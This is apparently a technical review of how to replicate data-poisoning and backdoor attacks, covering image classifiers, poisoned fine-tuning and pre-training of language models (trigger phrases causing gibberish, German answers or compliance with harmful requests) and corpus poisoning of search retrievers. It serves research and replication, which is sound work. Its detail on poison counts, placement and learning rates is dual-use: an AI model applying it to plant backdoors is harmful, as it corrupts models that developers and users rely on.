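Data augmentation may be a simpler explanation for the clean-label backdoor's drop to 1%. The rebuilt attack puts a single 3×3 patch in the lower right corner of each poisoned image. A common form of random cropping adds four pixels of padding on every side, then takes a random 32×32 crop. This keeps the whole patch only 31% of the time and removes it completely 40% of the time. Random horizontal flips then move half of the surviving patches to the left side.

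Turner and colleagues had a version of the attack that avoids this problem. Their released datasets have a checkerboard patch in all four corners, as Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021) describe in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*. At least one patch stays whole however the crop shifts the image, and a flip only swaps the left and right patches. The 1% therefore applies to the single-corner patch, and a replicator who wants to test Turner and colleagues' claim about augmented training should use four patches.

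#### Is SGD harder to poison than Adam?

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. Their figures support this for convex polytope, which did 25 points worse under SGD than under Adam, with a standard error of about 6. Feature collision did 9 points better under SGD, with a standard error of 7, so the optimiser may have made no difference to that attack.

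Even the convex polytope comparison is reported inconsistently. Its success rate under SGD is 19.09% in the main text but 12% in the appendix. A run of 100 trials can't produce 19.09%, but 21 successes in 110 trials would, so the two numbers probably come from separate runs. The appendix also lists the CIFAR-10 networks used in the study, but none of the ResNet-18 networks listed was trained with Adam. Either the list is incomplete, or the study changed the optimiser during fine-tuning, although the text says it did so during pre-training.

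As in crafting, the learning rate has to change with the optimiser, so *BackWeak* (2025) uses 0.0001 for SGD and 0.000001 for Adam. With these rates, the choice of optimiser had only a minor influence on the attack, although Adam generally did better on a harder dataset. The comparison covers the stage in which the attacker implants the backdoor, so it is only indirect evidence about victim training.

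### Batch size, learning rate and weight decay

In *Backdoors in Code Summarizers*, the victims are language models that write descriptions of computer code. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, average attack success fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at a batch size of 32. In the larger batch, a poisoned example usually shares its update with 31 clean ones, which dilute its effect.

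Part of the drop may have come from undertraining, since a larger batch also means fewer updates per epoch. At a batch size of 32, PLBART scored only 2.7 on a measure of description quality, while the other two models stayed above 17. A model that hasn't learned its main task may not have learned the backdoor either. Replicators can check for undertraining by reporting clean performance at every batch size.

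Batch size can also change the number of poisons. Some backdoor attacks add poisons to each batch during training, and *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) chose its batch sizes partly to keep the count exact. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a batch of 100 contains exactly 5 poisons. At 0.3%, the same batch should contain 0.3 poisons, so a program that rounds down would never add any. The study instead adds one poison to only some of the batches, in this case three in every ten. For one dataset it uses batches of 64 images, which can't match 5% exactly because that would require 3.2 poisons.

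These effects don't carry over to every attack. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) tests a backdoor in vertical federated learning, where each participant holds different features of the same examples. Batch size had no clear effect, and a higher learning rate made the attack more successful because the model learned its main task better in the same number of epochs. By contrast, *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) finds that in ordinary federated learning, a higher learning rate for the honest clients reduced the success of four attacks. This is probably because larger honest updates overwrite more of the malicious clients' contributions.

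Weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every update, is easy to copy wrongly because its effect also depends on the learning rate. With plain SGD, the shrinkage per update is the learning rate times the weight decay. Jin, Sun and Rinard train one network with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, and another with 0.02 and 0.0005, so both start with a shrinkage of 0.00001 per update. A replicator who combined the first network's learning rate with the second's weight decay would start with five times that shrinkage.

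### Architecture and unknown victims

An attacker may know the victim's network and still fail against it, or may fail because it is unfamiliar. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran experiments that help to separate these causes:

| Attack | Baseline victim | ResNet-18 victim | Victim unknown to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% (small AlexNet) | 4% | 4% (ResNet-18) |
| Convex polytope | 88% (ResNet-18) | 88% | 16% (MobileNetV2) |
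| Clean-label backdoor | 86% (narrow ResNet) | 80% | 86% (same as baseline) |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% (modified AlexNet) | 18% | 2% (ResNet-18) |

In the third column the attacker apparently crafts the poisons on ResNet-18 as well, while in the last column the poisons come from the baseline's crafting network. Feature collision scores 4% in both columns, so the attacker's not knowing the victim's network doesn't explain its failure. The hidden-trigger backdoor loses most of its success when the victim becomes a ResNet-18, and most of what remains when the attacker doesn't know the victim has changed.

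Feature collision can work on ResNet-18. When the victim retrains only the last layer, 50 poisons succeed in 23% of trials, even with a tight perturbation bound. In the experiment with a 4% success rate, the attack also used 50 poisons, but the victim retrained every layer on a much larger dataset. The 4% result therefore applies to that combination of architecture and training, not to ResNets in general.

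The clean-label backdoor lost only 6 points on ResNet-18, barely more than its standard error. Its victim trains from scratch, so the attack can't depend on the features of one pre-trained network. From the start, the attacker also crafts the poisons on a different network than the victim's.

#### Newer attacks against unfamiliar networks

Stronger attacks also do worse against victims the attacker hasn't seen. In the final benchmark, Bullseye Polytope's success rate was 85% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on TinyImageNet when the victim used the attacker's own pre-trained network, but 8.5% and 10.5% when the victim used networks the attacker hadn't seen. Replicators who can't match a high success rate should check whether the original victim used the same network used to craft the poisons.

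Averages over several victims also hide differences between them. Gradient matching succeeded in 26% of the benchmark's trials with victims trained from scratch, averaged over three architectures. It succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18, the architecture used to craft the poisons, which implies an average of about 16.5% on the other two. All three figures are correct, so a replicator can't tell which result to match if a paper reports one without naming the victims.

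#### Which layers the victim retrains

Whether the victim freezes part of the network can affect an attack's success more than which network the victim uses. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that plant a dormant backdoor in a pre-trained network, which the victim then fine-tunes on clean data. The success rate of one earlier attack fell from 99% to 0% when the victim fine-tuned every layer, because the attack relied on some layers staying frozen. In the paper's own tests, with full fine-tuning and a new task, earlier attacks often had success rates of only 1% to 3%. If a paper reports only that the victim "fine-tuned the model", the reader can't tell whether any layers were frozen.

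#### Networks differ in more than their architecture

Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, compared three networks and four triggers on CIFAR-10 and a set of flower photographs. They used standard backdoor poisoning, with relabelled images from other classes replacing 10% of the images in the attacker's class. The table gives the attack success rates:

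| Victim and dataset | Fixed black square | Randomly placed square | Sine wave | Low-variance pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, flowers | 75% | 64% | 24% | 26% |
| NasNet, flowers | 65% | 58% | 18% | 6% |
| NasNet-Mobile, flowers | 33% | 15% | 14% | 12% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 74% | 61% | 90% | 55% |
| NasNet, CIFAR-10 | 74% | 53% | 63% | 6% |
| NasNet-Mobile, CIFAR-10 | 67% | 43% | 79% | 16% |

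(The sine wave and the low-variance pattern cover the whole image faintly. The low-variance pattern uses directions in which the training images hardly differ.)

The effect of the architecture depends on the trigger. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 and NasNet are equally vulnerable to the black square, but the low-variance pattern works in 55% of cases on ResNet-50 and 6% on NasNet. A replicator who changed both the trigger and the network couldn't predict the result from the effect of each change alone.

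Some of the difference between architectures may come from how well and how long each network trained. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 classified at most 74% of clean images correctly, compared with about 93% for NasNet. Truong and colleagues stopped training once accuracy had not improved for five epochs, so training lasted about 15 epochs on average for ResNet-50 and 27 for NasNet-Mobile. The sample is also small. The study's 180 runs include only one for each combination of network, trigger and attacked class, so each figure averages five runs for the flower dataset and ten for CIFAR-10.

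A short extra stage of training on clean images can greatly weaken a backdoor. When Truong and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned networks on a smaller clean set, the black square's success rate on flowers fell from 75% to 8% for ResNet-50 and from 65% to 18% for NasNet. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. A replicator who adds such a stage to improve a model, or takes over a pipeline that has one, may remove the backdoor without noticing.

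### Regularisation

Truong and colleagues also tested four regularisation methods on ResNet-50, with the flower images and the black square. They trained ten models for each combination of method and attacked class, and kept all other settings the same. Without regularisation, the attack succeeded in 82% of cases on average. The same network, dataset and trigger gave 75% in their comparison of architectures, so the baseline differed by 7 percentage points within one study.

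The most effective regularisation method, soft-nearest-neighbours loss, lowered the attack's success rate to 51%. It adds a penalty based on how close the features of different classes are. Two other methods, which keep the network's raw outputs small or pull images of the same class together, had weaker effects. Manifold mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images' features, didn't give the same protection. Listing only "regularisation" in a table of design choices is therefore too vague.

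The results also varied much more between runs with soft-nearest-neighbours loss than with the other methods, so a replicator who did only one or two runs could get a success rate far from 51% in either direction.

#### Retuning on the poisoned data

Researchers usually choose the regularisation strength once, often on clean data, and keep it when they add the poisons. A real victim might tune it on the data it receives, including the poisons. In the influence formula, stronger regularisation enlarges the matrix $H$, whose inverse determines how far a poisoned point can move the model. A victim that responds to poisoning by increasing the regularisation therefore limits the damage.

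Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied this for indiscriminate attacks. Their victim has a small validation set of trusted, clean data and uses it to choose the penalty. The attacker knows this and optimises the poisons against the same validation set:

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{\text{val}},\hat\theta)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\; L(D_{\text{train}},\theta)+\frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

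Here $D_{\text{train}}$ includes the poisons $D_p$. The victim chooses $\lambda$ to lower the validation loss, while the attacker chooses $D_p$ to raise it. At each step, the program trains the model, computes how this loss depends on $\lambda$ and $D_p$, and updates both together.

The experiments used three tasks with two classes each: telling the digits 0 and 8 apart, trousers from pullovers, and airplanes from frogs. Each training set had 5,000 images, and the trusted set had 500, or 1,000 for airplanes and frogs. The attacker replaced up to 1,750 training images, or 35%, in groups of 350. All results are averages over ten random splits. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues show the test errors as curves, which follow this pattern for logistic regression:

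| How the victim sets the penalty | Error without poisons | Error as poisons increase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | low | rises sharply |
| Cross-validation on clean data, then fixed | low | rises sharply |
| Large fixed value | higher, especially for airplanes and frogs | rises moderately |
| Retuned on trusted data | about as low as with no penalty | rises moderately |

The retuned penalty grew as the attacker added poisons and then levelled off. Small neural networks with two hidden layers showed a similar pattern, and regularisation helped them even more than it helped logistic regression. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that earlier studies with a fixed penalty underestimated how well models withstand poisoning.

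That conclusion depends on the trusted data. With ordinary cross-validation on the poisoned training set, the validation folds would also contain poisons, so the victim might choose a setting that helps the attack. A replicator who retunes on the poisoned data without a clean validation set is therefore testing a different and possibly weaker defence.

The comparison also changes the attack, because the attacker crafts new poisons for each way of setting the penalty. The combined problem is hard and the attacker's search finds only a local solution, so some of the retuned victim's advantage might come from the search doing worse. However, the moderate results for a large fixed penalty suggest that much of it comes from regularisation itself. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also mention that stronger regularisation can sometimes make a filter for suspicious points less effective, as Koh, Steinhardt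 and Liang's results suggest.

The notation can also cause errors. The penalty's strength is $e^\lambda$, so the large fixed value $\lambda=\log(1{,}000)\approx6.9$ means a strength of 1,000. Entering 6.9 as the strength would make the penalty about 145 times too weak and the victim look more vulnerable than it should.

Attackers can retune as well. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* describes how an attacker could choose the malicious clients' settings to suit those of the honest clients. If a replicator changes only the victim's settings, attack success may drop partly because the attacker is still using the old ones. To match a published figure, a replicator should tune as the original did, and can then run the retuned versions separately.

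### Whether a defence survives a changed recipe

A defence can also look good because the victim's training recipe makes the attack weak. Jin, Sun and Rinard's defence looks for groups of training examples in which training on some improves the model's performance on the others in the group, but not on the rest of the data. It then removes the groups it judges to be poisoned. It kept attack success below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. In their main CIFAR-10 test, which used a standard backdoor and poisoned 5% of the source class, the attack without the defence succeeded more than 70% of the time for four of the eight class pairs, but 8% or less for three others. For automobiles labelled as cats, the rate was 1.4%, so the defence could barely lower it.

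Their main experiments train a pre-activation ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on the cleaned data. To check whether the results depended on this recipe, they repeated the standard CIFAR-10 backdoor test with 200 epochs of training, on both that network and a ResNet-32. The longer training is useful because it gives the model more chances to learn from any poisons the defence missed. But the check changes only part of the recipe and covers only one kind of attack. Replicators who copy it also need to train the victim without the defence under each recipe, so that they can tell a strong defence from a weakened attack.

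Changing the architecture also creates new choices for the rival defences. Spectral Signatures looks for unusual examples in the features of a chosen layer, and its published code specifies a layer for ResNet-32. For the other network, Jin, Sun and Rinard chose the layer with which the defence removed the most poison in their first scenarios. Another rival, which discards the examples the model fits worst, had published settings only for 5% poisoning, so they raised the discarded share from 2% to 4% for 10% poisoning and to 8% for 20%. These choices are reasonable, but they partly determine the reported result, in which Jin, Sun and Rinard's own defence succeeded in 22 of 24 scenarios and the next best in 5.

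### When a modern recipe refutes a claim

Despite the drops to 1% or 4%, the original claims can be defended as proofs of concept. One working example is enough to show that a kind of attack is possible, and an old network trained without augmentation is a legitimate place to find it. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that such papers are very valuable for understanding the threat.

Later attacks give this view some support. In the benchmark's modern setup, Bullseye Polytope did far better than convex polytope against a known network. An early attack that fails under a modern training recipe can still contain an idea that works after further development.

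Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that most of the differences between the original setups are unrelated to the attacker's goals or knowledge. A paper may assume that the attacker knows the victim's network, because this defines the threat. But leaving out augmentation doesn't describe any particular attacker, and a real attacker can't control whether the victim uses it. They conclude that many of the attacks don't pose a practical threat.

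Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. Feature collision's 4% success rate on ResNet-18 doesn't contradict Shafahi and colleagues' results on a small AlexNet, especially since the rebuilt attack reached 92% on that network. It does weaken the case for citing those results as evidence that the attack threatens image classifiers in general.

Convex polytope is a harder case, because the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper calls the attack "transferable". The 16% success rate on an unfamiliar network is therefore directly relevant to that claim. But that result comes from poisons crafted on one network, whereas Zhu and colleagues relied on crafting them against many, which also made the attack much stronger in the benchmark. A fair refutation would have to show that this stronger version also fails.

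Replicators can avoid much of this dispute by training two victims, one with the original recipe and one with a modern recipe. If only the first matches the published figure, the claim doesn't hold for every recipe. If neither matches, the published figure is in doubt. When the paper doesn't give the recipe, the replicator can try several that were common at the time. If the figure appears under only one of them, it depends on a choice the paper should have reported. If it appears under none, the original researchers need to explain it.

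## Poisoning language models and search collections

A language model trains on a long stream of documents, often in several stages, and writes free text, whereas an image classifier usually trains on a fixed set of pictures and outputs one of a few labels. Anyone replicating an attack on a language model therefore has to decide when the poisoned documents appear, which clean documents surround them, and what counts as success. Replicating an attack on a search system also requires deciding what counts as success, although many of these attacks do not change the training data.

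### A number of documents or a share of them

Studies of pre-training attacks used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Models of every size were trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and twice that amount. Each configuration was run with three random seeds.

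The training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on models of every size with 250, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The threshold therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, and it could differ by a factor of two between model sizes. However, the damage grew at a similar pace in all the models as they were trained on more poisoned documents, which supports the view that the number needed is nearly constant across sizes.

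A replicator who copies the poisoning percentage from one model to another could add too few documents for the attack to work. The 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Applying the second percentage to the smallest model would add only about 12 documents, fewer than the 100 that failed.

The pattern also held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger follows them. They fitted a formula to the success rate, where $\beta$ is the number of poisons and $n$ is the size of the dataset:

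$$\text{success rate}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

The rate stays the same when $0.86^{\beta}\ln n$ is constant. Increasing $n$ from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies $\ln n$ by 5/3, and about three extra poisons offset this. The formula only summarises these runs, and Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a different formula.

Some attacks may depend on the share of training examples that are poisoned rather than the number. The blog post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 and 6,000. Both datasets are 40% poison, so the share could explain the result. But 2,000 poisoned examples could also have been more than enough, so this comparison alone can't show whether the share or the number matters.

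Model size also affects the results. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data. A replicator who uses a smaller model to save money may therefore find the attack less effective.

### Order, density and learning rate

Souly and colleagues also varied how poisoned samples were distributed across training batches. To save computation, they resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints, from its halfway point. The attack made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned samples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and a poisoned batch came at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

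The frequency of poisoned batches had little effect, but the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model must be updated on poisoned data a certain number of times, and concentrating the poisons in fewer batches reduces the number of updates. When they filled whole batches with poison, the attack became strong after four batches of 1,024 sequences, or about 4,100 poisoned examples, compared with 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. Density can't explain the whole gap, because the two experiments also differ in the attack, the model and the learning rate. Still, a re-implementation that put all 250 poisons into a single batch would not test the published claim.

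In fine-tuning, the effect of the order depends on the learning-rate schedule. Souly and colleagues placed the poisons, together with an equal number of refusals, in three positions:

| Position of the poisons | Constant learning rate | Learning rate that falls steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | works | works about as well |
| All at the end | works with about 100 poisons or more | mostly fails |
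| All at the start | mostly fails | mostly fails |

Poisons placed at the start of training lose their effect because the model then trains on clean data. Poisons placed at the end fail when the learning rate falls over training, because the last updates are tiny. Surprisingly, with a constant learning rate, 20 poisons could be enough at the start but not at the end, and Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

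One of their figures also has a misleading step count. It shows the backdoor almost disappearing after 100,000 clean examples, which the caption equates with 32,000 steps. At the stated batch size of 32, 100,000 examples take only about 3,100 steps, so a replicator who copied the caption's step count would train for about ten times too long.

The learning rate had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, which lets customers set a multiplier for the learning rate. On 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20 as the multiplier rose from 1 to 16. With the multiplier fixed at 2, the number needed stayed between 50 and 90 as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method, so nobody can copy these settings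 exactly to an open model.

Results also depend on when the backdoor is measured. Several versions of the German backdoor had nearly perfect success right after poisoning, but faded at different speeds as the model continued training on clean text. One version faded faster than another at first but was stronger later. Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor more quickly. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers greatly weakened the same kind of backdoor. If a paper reports success before such further training and a replicator measures after it, their results can differ and both be correct.

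### When clean data strengthens a poison

In most of these results, clean data weakens a poison or has no effect on it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where a poison needs clean data to work.

Their main experiment uses Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They told one copy, the teacher, to answer everything in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy, the student, on 5,000 of these lists alone, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and answered everyone else in English.

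A larger dataset also means more training steps, so Clarke and colleagues trained another student on the 5,000 poisons alone for as many steps as the larger dataset required. It still never answered in German. Students trained on 100,000 poisons without clean data answered in German at most 4.0% of the time.

The effect also appeared in experiments without a teacher:

| Behaviour | Victim | Poison alone | Poison with clean data |
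|---|---|---|---|
| Answers Michael like someone from the 19th century | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% with 600 poisons | 71.9% after adding 20,000 clean examples |
| The same | Gemma-3-4b-it | at most 10.0% with 600 poisons | 77.3% after adding 20,000 clean examples |
| Gives harmful or hostile answers under a certain system prompt | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% with 970 poisons | 15.7% with 20% poison in 970 examples |
| Misreads other digits as 7 when they have a white patch | small image classifier | 9.8% with 500 poisons | 60.5% after adding 9,000 clean digits |

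In the first two rows, the poisons are outdated bird names from an 1838 book. In the third, they are answers meant to pass a test without doing the task, and the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) includes an instruction to give such answers. The third row's effect is the weakest because the untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain the results with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so the victim can't tell which of them goes with the trait. Regularisation favours the task, and the trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. In this model, the victim shows the following fraction of the trait when it sees the trigger:

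$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly regularisation limits the effects of the task and the trigger. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L\approx0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones ($q=0$) does not change it.

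The formula reproduces the general shape of the results but not all the details. It doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisons without any clean data. Risky financial advice also made Qwen3-8B misaligned on every kind of prompt without clean data, and adding clean data mainly confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger.

#### What a paper has to state about its clean data

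With 30,000 training examples in total, the rate of German answers was 0% when all were poisons or all were clean, and it peaked at a mix of the two. A replicator who tests a poison without clean data could therefore wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

The kind of clean data also affects the results. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with Alpaca, a common set of general instructions, the rate of German answers fell to 0%. When they replaced half, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% if the original model had written the answers to the instructions, and to 10.4% if the answers came with the dataset. In the misalignment experiment, the rate was 15.7% with the original clean data, 9.7% with Alpaca, and 6.0% with a set of mathematics problems.

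To rebuild an experiment that mixed in clean instruction data, a replicator therefore needs to know the number of clean examples, their task and format, the source of the answers, and whether any of them contain the trigger. If a paper leaves out these details, a failed replication is weak evidence against the attack, at least until the replicator has tried clean data that closely match the poisons.

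These results are consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found. For every poisoned harmful request, their fine-tuning data included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, so the contrast was present at every dataset size. Leaving out the refusals to simplify a replication would remove that contrast and change the experiment.

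Results can differ even when an experiment is fully described. Clarke and colleagues ran the 30,000-example experiment twice, changing only two things in the second set of runs: they generated new data and removed dropout (a form of regularisation that randomly switches off parts of the network). At 30% poison, the average rate of German answers was 58.7% in the first set and 36.7% in the second. The peak also shifted, to 46.0% at 35% poison. Each average comes from three runs, and individual runs with identical settings often differ by 20 points or more, so chance may explain part of the gap. The rise and fall in German answers as the share of poison increases is a more reliable finding than the exact rates.

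The evidence comes mainly from two small language models and from poisons that Clarke and colleagues built themselves. They didn't test pre-training or full fine-tuning of larger models.

### Fine-tuning method, batch size and prompts

Many fine-tuning experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Its main setting, the rank, determines how many parameters it adds. In tests that fine-tuned Gemma-3-4b-it on 15,000 poisons and 15,000 clean examples, ranks from 1 to 64 all gave average peak rates between 83% and 94%, so a replicator need not worry much if a paper omits the rank.

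Full fine-tuning also taught the model to answer in German, but in six of nine runs the behaviour later disappeared completely. This happened in none of the nine LoRA runs, though the fine-tuning method alone may not explain the difference, because the learning rate was five times higher for LoRA. Since the behaviour can disappear during training, a paper should say whether it reports the final model or the best epoch. In the main Qwen3-8B experiment, the average over runs was 86.7% at each run's best epoch and 72.0% at the end.

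The optimiser mattered more than the rank. With plain SGD, the model never answered in German at any of three learning rates, while three comparable runs with AdamW, a variant of Adam, peaked at 88% to 98%. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the SGD runs may have trained too little.

Larger batches strengthened Clarke and colleagues' attack but weakened the one in *Backdoors in Code Summarizers*. With 500 poisons among 100,000 clean examples, Clarke and colleagues' attack failed in every run with batches of 16, 32 or 64, even though smaller batches mean more updates. With batches of 256, which contain slightly more than one poison on average, the three runs peaked at 24%, 2% and 24%. Replicators who reduce the batch size to fit a smaller graphics card could cause the attack to fail without changing the data.

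Prompt wording is another design choice. In the number experiment, the teacher's prompt normally included the name Michael before the teacher wrote its list. When Clarke and colleagues instead added the name to the prompt afterwards, 30,000 poisons without clean data produced German answers in 28% to 70% of cases rather than none. One student learned five languages from five names when each name fitted its language, such as Pierre for French, but only two when the names were common American ones.

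The effect of prompt wording can also depend on the learning rate. Inoculation prompting puts a request for bad behaviour in the training prompts to make the model less likely to behave badly when a prompt contains no such request. In the financial-advice experiment, it cut the share of misaligned answers to ordinary prompts from 54.0% to 11.3% at a low learning rate, but had no clear effect at a higher one.

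### The judge of success

Judging free text requires a rule or another model, whereas a program can check an image classifier's label directly. For the gibberish attack, Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as success. Successful attacks raised perplexity by over 200, so a somewhat different threshold would not have changed the result. For harmful requests, they used GPT-4o to judge whether the victim model had complied. They chose the attack that makes the model switch to German partly because the switch is easy to measure objectively.

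Model judges are less dependable when the behaviour they are judging is vague. Clarke and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide whether answers showed a 19th-century persona, then checked 220 of the positive verdicts by hand. Their main rater found a coherent persona in 55.5% of these answers. On a subset of 40, this rater accepted 47.5%, while a stricter rater accepted 27.5%.

The checked answers came from Gemma-3-4b-it runs in which the highest average persona rate was 47.8%. If the main rater's proportion held for those runs, that rate would be about 27%. There would still be an effect, because answers to other names almost never received a positive verdict. But someone replicating the attack with a stricter judge could measure half the published rate on an identical model.

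Changing to a newer version of the judge can have the same effect. Clarke and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its alignment below 30 out of 100. For Claude Sonnet 5, they raised the threshold to 40 because that gave the best agreement between the two judges on 91,040 answers. A replicator who has to replace a retired judge can choose a new threshold the same way if the original answers are available.

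The score also depends on the temperature at which the victim generates its answers. A higher temperature makes the model choose less likely words more often. Souly and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for the gibberish test, while Clarke and colleagues used each model's default, 0.7 for Qwen3-8B and 1.0 for Gemma-3-4b-it. Suppose a model would start its reply in German 40% of the time at temperature 1, and in English otherwise. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely word, so it might never answer in German, and the same backdoor would score 0% instead of 40%.

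### Rerunning an attack on search collections

Corpus poisoning is a related attack on search systems. The attacker inserts passages into the searched collection but doesn't alter the search model's training data, so it isn't a poisoning attack in the strict sense. Replicators still face many of the same choices.

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) attacked dense retrievers, which turn each query and passage into a list of numbers (a vector) and return the passages whose vectors best match the query's. They crafted passages with HotFlip, a method that repeatedly replaces words to bring a passage's vector closer to those of a group of sample queries. They counted the attack as successful for a new query if at least one inserted passage appeared in the top 20 results.

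Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the original code on the same five retrievers and two collections. Natural Questions (NQ) has 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and MS MARCO has 8.8 million web passages. Zhong and colleagues report no seeds or repeated runs. Li and colleagues used five seeds for attacks with 1 and 10 passages, but ran the 50-passage attack only once because the code was so slow.

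| Retriever | NQ, 1 passage | NQ, 10 | NQ, 50 | MS MARCO, 1 passage | MS MARCO, 10 | MS MARCO, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 → 80.1 | 98.1 → 97.2 | 99.4 → 99.2 | 75.2 → 62.3 | 92.2 → 92.1 | 98.6 → 97.7 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 → 48.4 | 52.5 → 84.0 | 80.9 → 96.0 | 2.4 → 9.8 | 20.9 → 60.9 | 34.9 → 95.3 |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.8 → 1.3 | 18.8 → 7.0 | 0.1 → 0.0 | 2.6 → 0.0 | 13.9 → 4.7 |
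| DPR-mul | 0.0 → 0.0 | 10.6 → 7.0 | 28.3 → 24.4 | 0.0 → 0.5 | 4.7 → 2.3 | 16.3 → 25.6 |
| ANCE | 1.0 → 1.0 | 14.7 → 14.3 | 34.3 → 34.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 2.3 → 0.9 | 11.6 → 11.6 |

(Each cell gives the original success rate in percent, then the rate from the rerun. Contriever-ms is a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO.)

Most of the rerun's results are close to or below the originals, and Li and colleagues conclude that the findings are largely reproducible. The clear exception is Contriever-ms, where the attack with a single passage on NQ succeeded for 48.4% of queries, compared with 0.5% in the original paper. Li and colleagues suspect a typo in the original paper. They e-mailed the original team but had received no reply by publication.

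A typo could explain the 0.5%, but probably not the whole row, because all six Contriever-ms results were higher in the rerun. Zhong and colleagues also print the 80.9% in a second table, where passages of 20 and 100 tokens score 81.6% and 79.2%, so the 80.9% doesn't look like a typo. The choice of seed probably doesn't explain the difference either, because the 48.4% had a standard deviation of only 1.3 points over the five seeds. A difference that affects only this retriever, such as another version of the model, would fit the results better, but Li and colleagues don't report testing this.

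#### How many queries?

The rerun on MS MARCO probably used a test set of 43 queries, although both papers list 6,980. Every figure from a single rerun corresponds to a whole number of queries out of 43. For example, 95.3% is 41 out of 43, and 25.6% is 11 out of 43. MS MARCO also has a smaller test set with 43 queries.

The original table may mix the two sets. Its 11.6% for ANCE is 5 successes out of 43 queries, but its 0.1% for DPR-nq can't come from 43 queries, since a single success would give 2.3%. With so few queries, the change for DPR-mul from 16.3% to 25.6% is only four more successes and could be chance. The change for Contriever-ms with 50 passages, from 15 successes to 41, is far too large to be chance.

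#### A shortcut that should have changed nothing

Li and colleagues also rewrote the attack to make it faster. The original program compares a passage with each query in a batch and averages the results. The new one averages the queries' vectors first and makes a single comparison, which, together with other batch processing, cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes. The similarity score is a dot product, so both methods should give the same value:

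$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E_q(q)^{\top}E_p(a)=\left(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E_q(q)\right)^{\top}E_p(a)$$

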